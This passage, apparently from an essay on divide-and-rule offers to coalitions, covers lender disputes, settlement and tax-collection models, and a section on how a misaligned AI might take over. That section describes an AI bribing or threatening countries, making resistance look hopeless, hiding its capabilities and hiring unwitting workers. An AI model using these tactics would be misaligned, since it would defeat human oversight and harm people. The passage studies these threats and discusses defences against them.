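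Serta resembles Weingast's ruler, who funds the side payment with what he takes from the victim, more than a monopolist, who has to fund it from profits. But Serta's lenders had not been united. Some of the excluded lenders had proposed their own deal, which would have put them ahead of the rest. They lost a contest to be on the winning side, and neither Weingast's model nor the model of naked exclusion includes such a contest.

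Serta also promised to cover any losses the deal caused the favoured lenders. This protected them against the risk that a court would undo the deal, much as Buterin's attacker protects voters against the attack failing.

The excluded lenders went to court after the deal, and Serta filed for bankruptcy in 2023. The 2016 agreement allowed the company to buy back loans from some lenders and not others, either through an auction with detailed rules or through an "open market purchase", which the agreement did not define. Serta had called its deal an open market purchase. In December 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it was not one, in an opinion by Judge Andrew Oldham (revised as Oldham 2025, *Excluded Lenders v. Serta Simmons Bedding*). Restructuring GlobalView's *US Fifth Circuit Puts Serta Simmons Uptier Transaction to Bed* (2025) explains that an open market has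 to be generally open to various buyers and sellers, and Serta had approached chosen lenders in private. The court also struck out the promise to cover the favoured lenders' losses.

The Supreme Court declined in November 2025 to hear the case, which went back to the bankruptcy court for a decision on damages. *LME Litigation in Focus* (Barefoot, Kessler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the excluded lenders had recovered little in the bankruptcy, and that the damages suit was still going on in July 2026, six years after the exchange.

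The ruling depended on three words in one contract, and it binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Fifth Circuit Pushes Back on Uptier Transactions in Serta* points out. In the same month, a New York appeals court rejected a challenge to an uptier by Mitel, reasoning that sophisticated lenders could have prohibited the deal in their contract but had not. A year later, a district court in Texas upheld another uptier, by the aircraft-parts supplier Wesco, and the losing lenders appealed. Lenders who want equal treatment therefore have to write it carefully into the loan agreement.

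### Lenders who promise not to deal alone

Lenders have also begun to sign *cooperation agreements*, in which they promise not to negotiate with the borrower individually. Debtwire's *Optimum Communications claims its creditors control leveraged finance market in antitrust attack* describes the usual terms. Two thirds of the group must typically consent to any deal, and dissenters cannot opt out. Members may sell their loans only to buyers who also join, and anyone who breaks the agreement can face a claim for damages.

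The largest known agreement involves lenders to Optimum Communications, an American cable company formerly called Altice USA. Its loan documents let it make deals of this kind with a majority of its lenders. In July 2024, lenders including Apollo, BlackRock and JPMorgan signed an agreement that, by Optimum's account, covered 99 percent of its debt. Some of them told the company privately that they were interested in a deal but were not allowed even to discuss it. Optimum counted 45 new groups of this kind in the United States in 2024, up from an average of four a year from 2018 to 2023.

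Optimum sued its lenders in November 2025, calling the group a "classic illegal cartel". It argued that the lenders were fixing prices and boycotting it, and that a lack of alternatives had made it pay about two percentage points too much interest on a $1 billion loan. Optimum had not seen the lenders' agreement, so its description of the terms is partly guesswork.

The lenders asked the court to dismiss the case in February 2026. They argued that antitrust law does not stop creditors from working together when a borrower tries to renegotiate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apollo, BlackRock, Oaktree Ask Judge to Toss Altice Lawsuit* (2026). The judge let the exchange of evidence go ahead while she considered the request. In July, Barefoot and colleagues thought Optimum's suit was unlikely to succeed.

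The company looked for other ways to pressure its lenders. In June 2026 its owner, Patrick Drahi, was using a possible $4 billion tax bill as leverage against bondholders, according to Accounting Today's *Bondholders forced to reckon with $4B tax threat in bitter credit feud* (2026). In September several lenders sued Optimum and Drahi, alleging that they had fraudulently tried to avoid paying their debts (Neenan, 2026, *Creditors Sue Optimum, Allege Fraudulent Schemes to Address Billions in Debt*). By October the two sides were close to a deal that would give the lenders control of the company and settle the litigation, according to press reports summarized by Hearn (2026, *Debt-Plagued ISP Optimum Close to Handing the Keys to Lenders, Resolving Litigation*). Talks were still under way when Optimum skipped $76 million of interest due on December 1 (Hooke, 2026, *Optimum risks default after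 missing a $76 million payment*).

More than two years after the agreement, Optimum was still bargaining with its lenders as a group, as the models would predict once no member can accept an offer alone. But Optimum had over $20 billion of long-term debt, more than $6 billion of it due in 2027, so its lenders might have been in a strong position even without the agreement.

The same kind of contract can also divide lenders. Selecta, a European company, restructured its debts in 2025 with a favoured group of noteholders who had a cooperation agreement among themselves. The excluded noteholders sued under antitrust law that October and later called their notes worthless or nearly so. According to CreditSights' *Selecta*, they argue that earlier rulings protected cooperation for the benefit of all creditors, while this group cooperated against some of them. The favoured noteholders replied that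 American antitrust law does not cover a foreign transaction, according to Swissinfo.

Optimum similarly accuses the leaders of its lenders' group of wanting to squeeze out smaller lenders in a bankruptcy. If a deal needs the consent of two thirds, the remaining third still has to rely on the other members' goodwill or on a rule requiring equal treatment.

### A defendant and many plaintiffs

Lawsuits over a shared harm, such as a polluted water supply, often have a large fixed cost, because the plaintiffs need the same scientific evidence however many of them sue. Yeon-Koo Che and Kathryn Spier (2008) showed in *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement* how a defendant can take advantage of this. The defendant is the payer and the plaintiffs are the members of the coalition. Each plaintiff who settles leaves the others with a larger share of the cost.

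Suppose three plaintiffs each have a claim worth 10, and a trial costs them 18 in all.

| Plaintiffs who go to trial | Total award | Shared cost | Each plaintiff's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 30 | 18 | 4 |
| Two | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| One | 10 | 18 | −8, so she drops the case |

The defendant has to settle with only two of the three plaintiffs, because the last cannot afford to go on alone. It offers the first plaintiff slightly more than 4, the most she could get at trial. Once she settles, the second can get at most 1, so an offer just above 1 is enough for him. The third gets nothing. The defendant pays about 5 in total. At trial, it would have paid 30 in damages, of which the plaintiffs would have kept 12 after costs.

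If the defendant approaches the plaintiffs one at a time, it can pay even less. If the first refuses, the defendant can settle with each of the other two for about 1, which leaves the first unable to sue. She can foresee this, so she settles for a token sum, and then the other two can't go to trial either. Che and Spier also find that the plaintiffs' problem gets worse as their number grows.

These settlements save the 18 that a trial would have cost, but a company that expects to pay 5 for causing 30 of harm has less reason to avoid causing it. Che and Spier's paper is theoretical, so we cannot learn from it how often defendants settle this way. Settlement terms are often confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to find out.

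### What lawsuits leave out

Most of what we know about Google's contracts and Serta's loans comes from lawsuits, and people sue only in some cases. When a divide-and-rule offer works perfectly, each member accepts a token sum because resistance looks hopeless. Members may never learn that the others felt the same way, and their losses may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The excluded lenders in the Serta case, by contrast, were investment funds with a great deal of money at stake. Court records therefore probably contain too many expensive offers and wealthy victims, and too few of the cheap offers that are most worrying in the models.

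Court records also leave out most of the offers that members refused, since a failed offer usually gives no one grounds to sue. Without those refusals, we can't calculate a success rate. Historians face a similar problem with rulers. Mobutu, for example, attracted attention partly because he stayed in power for so long.

Court cases can establish that powerful parties make such offers, and on what terms, but they are poor evidence of how often the offers work or why members accept them. The judges in the Serta case had to decide what "open market purchase" meant, and their decision did not depend on whether each lender had expected the others to accept. Many disputes between lenders are settled before a court decides anything.

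### Ranked threats against tax debtors in Lima

A field experiment can avoid these problems because the researchers decide who gets which offer and observe everyone's response. *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, by Sylvain Chassang, Lucía Del Carpio and Samuel Kapon, describes one they ran with a district government in Lima, Peru. The district took the role of the payer, but used threats instead of payments. The members were people who owed property tax.

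Suppose ten people each owe 10, and the tax office has enough staff to pursue only one of them, who would then lose 15 including fees. If nobody has paid and the office picks someone at random, each person expects to lose 1.5 by not paying, which is less than the 10 they owe, so nobody pays. If nine have paid, the tenth is certain to be pursued and pays too. Nobody paying and everyone paying are both equilibria, and under random enforcement nobody has reason to pay until the other nine have.

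The office can solve this by ranking them. It tells the first person that she is the one it will pursue. She would rather lose 10 than 15, so she pays. The office can then make the same threat to the second person, and so on down the list. All ten pay, and the office never has to pursue anyone. The ranked offers to the fruit growers worked in much the same way, with each departure making the next easier to obtain.

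The Lima experiment covered more than 13,000 taxpayers. The researchers ranked taxpayers by how much money the district could expect to collect from each, relative to the enforcement capacity needed to collect it. The district sent its threats in small batches so that people would believe them. As people paid, it used the freed capacity to threaten the next batch. Credible threats led people to pay, and the researchers estimated that this method would raise revenue by roughly 10 percent for the same number of collection actions.

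The Lima experiment shows more convincingly than any of the court cases that ranking members can work outside the laboratory. It also served a public purpose, since the money paid for local services. The gain was much smaller than in the example, where revenue rises from almost nothing to the full amount. Real taxpayers differ in how much they can pay and how seriously they take an official letter, and some pay without any threat.

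The debtors in Lima were also not an organized coalition. Each benefited when others kept the tax office busy, but they had made no agreement and mostly did not know each other. An organized group would have been harder to break. In the example, the first person on the list loses only 5 more by refusing than by paying, and her refusal would use up all the office's capacity. The other nine could cover her loss by giving her less than 0.6 each, and each would keep the 10 they owe.

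## How might a misaligned AI use such offers on people?

The payers in these cases were companies and governments. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could in principle use the same tactic. People can stop an AI if enough of them refuse to run it, supply it or work for it, so it might try to win some of them over. The argument that an AI might do this rests on scenarios, models and historical comparisons, though research from 2026 shows how well AI systems can already do some of what the tactic requires.

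### Technology for countries that collaborate

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies risks from advanced AI, described one such scenario to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. A group of AI systems has taken over the software meant to control them, but people could still destroy the data centres they run on. The AIs therefore bargain with human factions for protection and resources. They offer advanced technology to countries that have fallen behind in AI, in exchange for help building robots or data centres that the AIs control.

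A lagging country might accept because it fears its rivals more than it fears the AI. If it refuses, the rivals stay ahead, and some other government may take the deal anyway. Shulman expects an AI to combine such offers with threats against countries and individual leaders.

Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments, including that treating its partners well afterwards would require little of it. He admitted that trust would be a problem, but thought the AI could provide some benefits that a government could check immediately.

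Suppose five countries could each host the AI, and it needs only one of them (N = 5, N\* = 1). Each country loses 100 if the AI finds a host, and each country that accepts gets technology worth 10. A country should refuse if it is sure the other four will, but it does better by accepting if it thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that all four will refuse. If the countries decide independently and are equally likely to refuse, refusing is the better choice only when that likelihood is above 56 percent. With twenty countries, the figure is 89 percent.

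The five countries are in a stag hunt, where each does best if all refuse the offer but is better off accepting if it expects others to accept. Shulman's remark that someone else may accept is therefore an argument for accepting. If all five accept, they get technology worth 50 and lose 500.

### Disunity without payments

In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) ask why people threatened by AI don't unite against it. They focus on the split between people who worry about present harms, such as artists already losing work to AI, and people who worry about future ones. The opponent in their model is the AI industry and its supporters, not a misaligned AI.

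The model treats the conflict as a series of battles. A movement that splits into several parts can survive more defeats, but each part is weaker. For example, against a united opponent with twice its strength, a united movement has a 33 percent chance of winning. The chance falls to 24 percent if the movement splits into two parts and to 17 percent if it splits into three.

Uniting requires a sacrifice from each member, and any member can veto it. In the example, uniting two parts raises the chance of winning by about 9.5 percentage points, so a member will agree only if victory is worth more than 10.5 times the sacrifice. Members may refuse because they care little about the future or underestimate what they would lose. They may also be "defeatist", thinking the opponent too strong to beat, or "complacent", thinking it too weak to worry about.

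In Park and Tegmark's model, the opponent never pays anyone. Some members are "collaborationists", who believe they would gain if the other side won, but they hold that belief from the start.

If we add payments to the model, a small one could break the movement. If victory is worth 100 to each member and uniting costs 2, each expects to gain about 7.5 from uniting. An opponent could offer one member 8 to use the veto, and every other member would lose the expected 7.5. A defeatist would accept much less. This is a reason to think members might be cheap to buy, but the model provides no evidence that anyone would try.

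### The conquistadors' allies

Shulman also compared an AI takeover to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, develops the comparison.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

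Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor, and later allied with some of the Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually had about a thousand European soldiers and also depended on local allies.

Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with only a moderate advantage in technology and diplomacy can sometimes conquer a much larger society. He suggested imagining an AI takeover as a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers end up ruling both sides.

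A reader of the post objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Citing books by Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, the reader argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases had devastated American societies, while African societies, which had immunity, held out until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo first conceded that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed. His best counterexample is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war but captured ports rather than whole empires.

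The sources are also a problem. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts recast the conquest as a just war. Writers with that aim may have exaggerated how willingly local people joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

Disease may explain why so few Spaniards could win, but they still needed allies and still betrayed them. The people of Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important allies, were already considering a revolt against the Aztecs, and he offered to help. He did not break up an alliance against him by paying members to leave. The Tlaxcalans knew the Aztecs but could not have known what Spanish rule would bring. Their case is therefore better evidence that people misjudge the aims of someone who makes them an offer than that they will accept a small payment when they understand what they will lose.

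### What it would cost to win people over

Besides countries, the coalition's members could include companies, officials and an AI developer's own staff, who could each help to stop a misaligned AI. The threshold would depend on what the members had to do together.

| Members | How they could stop the AI | How many the AI must win over |
|---|---|---|
| Countries able to host it | All of them refuse | One |
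| Companies that supply its chips or power | Enough of them stop supplying it | Enough to meet its needs |
| Officials who vote on a shutdown | A majority votes for it | Enough to prevent a majority |
| Staff who have seen it misbehave | Any one of them raises the alarm, if others will act on it | All of them |

What members would lose depends on the AI's goals. If they would die, no payment would be enough, because they would lose the payment too. If they would live comfortably but no longer govern themselves, some might put a price on that loss, as the seller's customers could.

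Almost no payment would persuade a pivotal member who understands this, so the AI can't do what the seller did when it paid seven customers in full. Sequential offers would also be much less effective, because if no payment would persuade the last members, the earlier ones have good reason to hold out.

The AI could offer an exemption instead of money. Suppose a member will lose 100 if the AI wins, and it promises to spare her if she helps. She is certain it will win with her help, but thinks there is only a 5 percent chance it would keep its promise. Her expected loss if she accepts is therefore 95.

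| Chance that her refusal would stop the AI | Expected loss if she refuses | Expected loss if she accepts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 95 | Refuse |
| 40% | 60 | 95 | Refuse |
| 5% | 95 | 95 | Either |
| 1% | 99 | 95 | Accept |

A person who receives such an offer should accept it whenever the AI is more likely to keep its promise than her refusal is to stop the AI. She can end up accepting even a promise she hardly believes if she thinks the outcome is already settled. The AI would therefore gain more from making resistance look hopeless than from raising its offers.

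This calculation assumes that she cares only about herself. She might refuse to help even a side that was sure to win, as a minority of people did in laboratory experiments with small stakes.

A person who accepts such an offer may also not know that she is helping an AI take power. All the main models of exclusion and vote buying assume that members know what they will lose. Someone who thinks she is doing an ordinary job sees no loss and asks for no compensation for it, so the AI has to pay her only the normal wage.

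### Could an AI keep its side of a bargain?

Some people might help an AI willingly. For example, someone might live under hostile rulers who are building AI but are bad at working together and keeping promises. That person might side with the AI, expecting a decent chance of a reward if it won. They might expect less from the rulers, even if some of the rulers meant well.

The trust an AI needs to recruit people for a takeover could also make the takeover unnecessary, though. If AIs can make promises that people have reason to believe, they could trade with people peacefully instead. An AI could sell its work, acquire property and gain influence within the law. People could retire on the proceeds, although their influence would gradually decline.

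An AI seeking total control and one willing to share power may behave alike at first. Both have reason to keep their promises while people can still punish them, so early honesty is weak evidence of what either would do later.

The two kinds of deal also require different amounts of trust. The member in the table would help with a takeover for a 5 percent chance of a reward if she thought resistance was hopeless, but she would not give up a secure position for the same promise. An AI could therefore be trustworthy enough to recruit desperate people but not to make a peaceful settlement attractive to everyone else.

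*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what an AI would have reason to give people once it became powerful. In the model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI may produce less without people's cooperation. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most the share of its output that it would lose without their cooperation.

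For example, if AI lets people produce five times as much from the same resources, they need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before AI. An indifferent AI would leave them that much only if it would otherwise lose more than a fifth of its output. Once it can do everything itself, it has no reason to leave them anything, unless they can still do it serious damage.

Shulman's point that an AI could treat people well with few of its resources does not solve this problem. Mohseni agrees that economic growth could make this possible, but that alone gives an AI that doesn't care about people no reason to do it. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, is more hopeful. He argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. But an AI with open-ended goals would probably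 also want their land, energy and materials.

The model also shows who might do well for a time. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A group that alone controls something essential can demand much more. In one of Mohseni's calculations, even if the AI does not care about such a group, the group stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent. Well before that point, everyone else is better off only if the AI cares about them. Like a veto buyer, the group can earn a lot from an arrangement that harms the rest, but the payments end when the AI no longer needs it.

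The AI is therefore like Myerson's leader who expects to be secure after winning. Mohseni uses a similar idea from the theory of war, that a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms.

### A payer that can talk to everyone

An AI would have some advantages that a monopolist or a ruler lacks, but its promises might be worth less.

| | Monopolist | Ruler | Misaligned AI |
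|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it can approach | Mainly its customers | Mainly people in its territory | Potentially anyone it can reach online, many at once |
| Tailoring its offers | Needs staff to negotiate them | Needs officials and informers | Could write a different offer for each person |
| Keeping them secret | Courts may force it to disclose contracts | Can punish people who talk | Could hide its identity, but any recipient might report it |
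| Paying for them | Uses its profits | Uses taxes and confiscated property | Could use money it has earned or stolen, or its technology |
| Reason to pay after winning | A court may enforce the contract | It may need support again | It may need nobody |

The bidders in Fehrler and Schneider's experiment often misjudged offers that had to be unequal. An AI would find the arithmetic easy but would still need to know what each person wanted. Shulman suggests that it could learn a lot by stealing private information.

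Technology is an unusual payment because the payer can give it to one member and still offer it to the next. The seller's budget limited how many customers it could pay, but an AI could give the same design to many countries. However, much of the design's value to a lagging country comes from catching up with rivals, and that value shrinks if the rivals get it too.

Recent experiments show that AI already has a large advantage over humans in persuasive conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who could choose the issues and prepare in advance, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

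The debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a non-political chat did, and the canvassers moved them 6.9 points more. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. None of the 275 people who argued against the AI in the first two studies was clearly more persuasive than it.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could rarely tell when their partner was making things up.

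The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In another study, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to the canvassers.

But among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A temporary change of mind could be enough to get someone to sign a binding contract. It would be less useful to a payer who, like Weingast's ruler, needs people to stay passive year after year, unless the AI kept talking to them.

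These results also don't show whether an AI could instil the beliefs on which the models depend. The AI argued about policy and asked for pennies. It did not try to persuade anyone that their neighbours would give in, or that they should betray their employer or country. The participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, and the typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that an AI may not be able to reach the people it wants to persuade, or hold their attention for that long. Shulman likewise told Patel that persuasion has limits, because people often resist it.

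### AI agents that hire people

An AI without a body can pay people to do physical tasks. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (AI systems that can carry out tasks by using other software) hire people. By December it advertised more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire.

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 listings from the marketplace about two weeks after it opened. The median payment was $25 per worker. About a third of the listings came through channels designed for software, although a person could have been directing the software. The listings attracted more than 50,000 applications, so finding willing people was not difficult.

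Workers could not reliably tell who was employing them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 listings as coming from a human, including all those posted through the software channels.

Later evidence suggests that people still did most of the hiring. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from the end of May. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reported in October that 87 percent of them had a human label and only 72 had an agent or bot label. Those 72 came from 20 displayed names. The labels may be wrong, but the site's founder also said that most listings came from people who run or use agents.

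The jobs are mostly small. An artist in Budapest paid someone $70 to spend two hours holding a sign that said an AI had hired them. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in slow circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video, though the listing did not explain why.

The Porto job shows that people will follow a stranger's instructions without knowing what the instructions are for. The job was harmless, and nobody on the site is known to have been paid to abandon a joint resistance. But a worker who doesn't know the purpose of a task can't weigh the harm it might do to others, so they have no reason to ask for more than the usual fee.

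The website also partly solves the problem of trust by holding payments in escrow, where a third party keeps the money until the work is done. Even so, 35 of the 37 completed listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's data recorded no worker as hired. Escrow also works only for payments an AI can make now, not for a promise of good treatment after a takeover.

### Would an AI need allies, and could it approach them safely?

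An AI strong enough to win may not need human allies. Shulman makes part of this point when he says that an AI that can make its allies much stronger needs fewer of them. In another of his scenarios, people build so many robots and automated weapons that an AI can take over just by refusing to obey orders.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is mainly about people using AI to seize power, argues that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. These workers could even replace people who had supported the coup. The same would apply if an AI were seizing power for itself.

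Offers would therefore matter most while an AI had something valuable to give but still depended on people. Nobody knows how long that period would last. An AI might prefer to wait until it was over, but Shulman points out that people might meanwhile discover its plans or replace it with a newer system that has different goals. An AI facing these risks might bargain early, when it still needed many people and they could still stop it.

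But early offers would be risky for the AI, because anyone who receives one can report it. If each person has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, an AI that approaches 10 people has about a 60 percent chance that nobody reports it. If it approaches 50, the chance is about 8 percent. The sequential model implies that many small members may be cheaper to buy than a few large ones, but approaching more people also makes the AI more likely to be caught.

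A comment on *Making deals with early schemers*, a discussion of deals people might offer to AIs, argues that negotiating is riskier for the AI because people may learn its private information and remember it, while the AI by default forgets the conversation.

Mohseni's model suggests that a highly capable AI may do best by pretending to be weaker if people would halt it once they recognized how capable it was. But people are easier to divide when they think the payer will win. If the AI demonstrates its strength to a possible ally, it also gives that ally evidence that someone should shut it down.

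An offer is less likely to be exposed if the recipient has reasons to stay silent. A government that wants the technology might hide the offer from its rivals, and an official who has already taken money might fear prosecution. Someone who believes they have accepted an ordinary job wouldn't know there was anything to report.

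## What can a coalition do to protect itself?

A company or an AI that wants to break up a coalition usually has to pay some members more than others, hold them to the bargain and outspend anyone who wants them to stay. Members can make each of these harder. They can also talk in private, hide who resisted, agree in advance on what to resist or promise, as some lenders have, not to make separate deals.

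### Equal terms for everyone

A rule that everyone must get the same offer stops the payer from compensating only the members it needs. For example, the seller who could afford to pay seven customers in full could not afford to pay all ten.

American takeover law has a rule of this kind for *tender offers*, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. The SEC's *Amendments to Tender Offer Rules* (1986), from the American securities regulator, require a bidder to open its offer to every holder of the class of shares it wants and to pay each seller the highest price it pays anyone in that offer.

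Suppose a company has 100 shareholders, each with a holding worth 10. A raider who controls 51 percent of the shares can loot the company, taking 4 from each holding and leaving it worth 6. If the raider could choose 51 shareholders and pay them just over 10 each, it would spend about 510 and get holdings worth 306 plus loot worth 400. Its profit of about 196 would come entirely from the other 49 shareholders. If the raider had to buy all 100 holdings at that price, it would pay slightly more than the 1,000 it would get from the holdings and the loot.

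But American law also lets a bidder seek only 51 percent, as long as it takes the same fraction from everyone who accepts. Suppose the raider offers 7 per holding on these terms. Shareholders who expect the bid to succeed will accept, because refusing would leave them with a holding worth 6. If all of them accept, each ends up with about 6.51 in cash and remaining shares, a loss of about a third. As with the seller's uniform offers, the equal-treatment rule protects shareholders who can agree to refuse, but not those who expect everyone else to accept.

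A bidder can also pay chosen shareholders for something other than their shares, for example by giving managers who own stock a generous job or severance package. Neimeth (2002) complained in *Inconsistent application of the SEC's “all holders‐best price” rule* that courts disagreed about which of these payments broke the rule. Bidders were therefore replacing tender offers with mergers, which were not always better for shareholders. The SEC's *Amendments to the Tender Offer Best-Price Rules* (2006) limited the rule to what a bidder pays for the shares themselves and made an exception for employment compensation and severance. The exception makes honest takeovers easier, but it also lets a bidder disguise a side payment as compensation.

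Some offers do harm even when every member can get the same contract. In *Robust Exclusion Through Loyalty Discounts*, Elhauge and Wickelgren (2010) study a seller that promises loyal buyers a fixed discount from whatever price it charges everyone else. If the seller cuts its price to win a buyer who hasn't signed, it must also cut the price for those who have. It therefore competes less hard, and the rival can charge more too. This raises prices for all the buyers, but each one considers only her own share of the harm when deciding whether to sign.

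With enough buyers, and a rival whose costs are not too far below the seller's, there is no equilibrium in which every buyer refuses the seller's contract. There is one in which they all sign and the rival stays out, even if entry costs it nothing. When demand falls in a straight line as price rises, three buyers can be enough if the rival's cost advantage is under 10 percent and the seller's costs are under 28 percent of the price at which buyers would stop buying. With twenty buyers, the 28 percent limit rises to 80 percent. To protect buyers, an equal-treatment rule would have to forbid charging loyal buyers a different price from others, since every buyer already has access to the same contract.

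### Taking the payment and breaking the deal

A seller gains nothing by paying customers to sign exclusive contracts if they can then buy from the rival anyway. Courts often let someone break a contract if they pay *expectation damages*, enough money to leave the other side as well off as if the contract had been kept.

Suppose all ten customers have signed, and the rival enters and offers them the low price. Any customer who breaks her contract owes the seller the 10 it would have earned from her, but she gains 14 from the lower price, so she comes out 4 ahead. The rival can expect to win customers who have signed, so the contracts don't keep it out. Simpson and Wickelgren (2007), in *Naked Exclusion, Efficient Breach, and Downstream Competition*, show that breaking contracts in this way defeats naked exclusion when the buyers are final consumers.

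The defence works because a monopoly price costs customers more than it earns the seller. In an honest contract, the seller loses little from the defence, since the damages make up for its lost profit. But the defence depends on what a court will enforce, because a customer who had to pay 15 for leaving would stay. The seller could also discourage her from leaving by holding back its payment until she had kept her side of the deal, although she would then have to trust it to pay.

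Breach is less useful when the buyers are competing shops. Competition makes them pass most of the saving from a cheaper supplier on to shoppers, so they gain little from it and may sign an exclusive contract for a small payment. Shoppers bear the loss but have no contract to breach. Simpson and Wickelgren find that a supplier can then exclude a rival even if the shops can breach and the rival doesn't need a minimum number of customers.

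Fumagalli and Motta (2006), in *Exclusive Dealing and Entry, when Buyers Compete*, reach the opposite result for shops that compete fiercely. A single shop free to buy from the cheaper rival would take so much business from the others that its orders alone would be enough for the rival to enter the market, so no shop wants to sign an exclusive contract. Where competition is only moderate, Gratz and Reisinger (2011), in *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive*, argue that exclusive contracts might help shoppers, because the rival has to set a very low wholesale price before a shop will pay damages for breaking its contract.

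### Outbidding the payer

A rival supplier benefits when buyers stay free and could make them a better offer. In Karlinger and Motta's *Exclusionary Pricing When Scale Matters*, an established seller and a more efficient rival announce their prices at the same time. The seller already has enough users to make its product useful, as an established operating system does, but the rival's product is worthless until enough new buyers choose it.

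Suppose there are two buyers, each willing to pay up to 10, and the rival needs both. The seller's cost is 8 per buyer. If each firm must charge everyone the same price, a rival with any cost below 8 can win by charging 8.

If the firms can charge each buyer a different price, the seller can charge one buyer 6 and the other 10. The seller then breaks even and leaves the rival with too few users. The seller could offer the low price to either buyer, so the rival has to charge both 6 or less. The rival can win only if its own cost is 6 or less.

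| New buyers | How many the rival needs | Rival's highest workable cost, same price for all | Rival's highest workable cost, targeted prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Just under 8 | 6 |
| 3 | Any 2 | Just under 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | Just under 8 | 4 |

In earlier work, Robert Innes and Richard Sexton did not give the rival the same power to target its prices as the seller. Karlinger and Motta do, but the rival still struggles. It has to protect every buyer the seller might win over, while the seller needs to win over only enough of them to succeed. The rival's task is easier if it can manage without some of the buyers, so this defence is weakest for a coalition that needs all its members.

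A buyer who expects too few others to switch also gains nothing from a better price, since the rival's product would be useless to her. Karlinger and Motta find that the seller can always keep the whole market in this way, under either kind of pricing, unless the buyers coordinate.

### Paying members to refuse, or charging them to leave

Ben and Cal can make Ada a counteroffer themselves if no outside ally will. If she accepts the company's offer of 10 to stay out of court, she ends up at 0 instead of −1, so they could keep her by promising slightly more than 1 between them. Even if the company offered her all of the 24 it stands to earn, they could keep her by promising slightly more than 15. Ben and Cal would then each finish at about −8.5, still better than −10.

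Karlinger and Motta, like Segal and Whinston, rule out such payments between buyers. In practice, Ben and Cal might each wait for the other to pay. Ada might also make up an offer so that she can collect the compensation, or agree with the company to split it.

The company could defeat the pact by offering 24 to whichever farmer accepts first. All three would then need compensation for refusing, and nobody would be left to provide it.

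A pact that charges members for leaving avoids this problem. Suppose a farmer who drops out must pay the other two 9 each to cover the harm her departure does them. Ada would then leave only for more than 27, which the company can't afford. If the diversion were worth 40 to the company, it could pay Ada enough to compensate all three farmers. The pact would therefore stop only deals that cost the farmers more than the company gains.

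Such a pact needs a court to enforce it, or deposits from the farmers in advance. A deposit of 18 may be more than a small farmer can spare. The pact also punishes anyone who has to leave for an honest reason, such as illness.

The farmers could also try to increase the number of them the company has to pay off. Suppose the law let Ada and Ben each sue alone at a cost of 1. The company would have to pay each of them just over 9, about 18 in all, and would still make a profit. If Cal could sue alone too, the total would rise to about 27 and the company would give up. Like a lone veto buyer, a single member with this power may protect only herself, but several can make the attempt too expensive.

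But the power has to be a veto over giving in, not a veto over uniting like the one in Park and Tegmark's movement. The drawback is that one stubborn member can block a settlement everyone else wants, or demand payment for allowing it.

### Making offers to the payer's own side

The payer may depend on a coalition too. The leader in Myerson's model needs his captains, who have good reason to doubt that he will reward them, so his opponents could try to buy some of them. Similarly, if several AIs had a joint plan that depended on secrecy, people would need only one of the AIs to reveal it.

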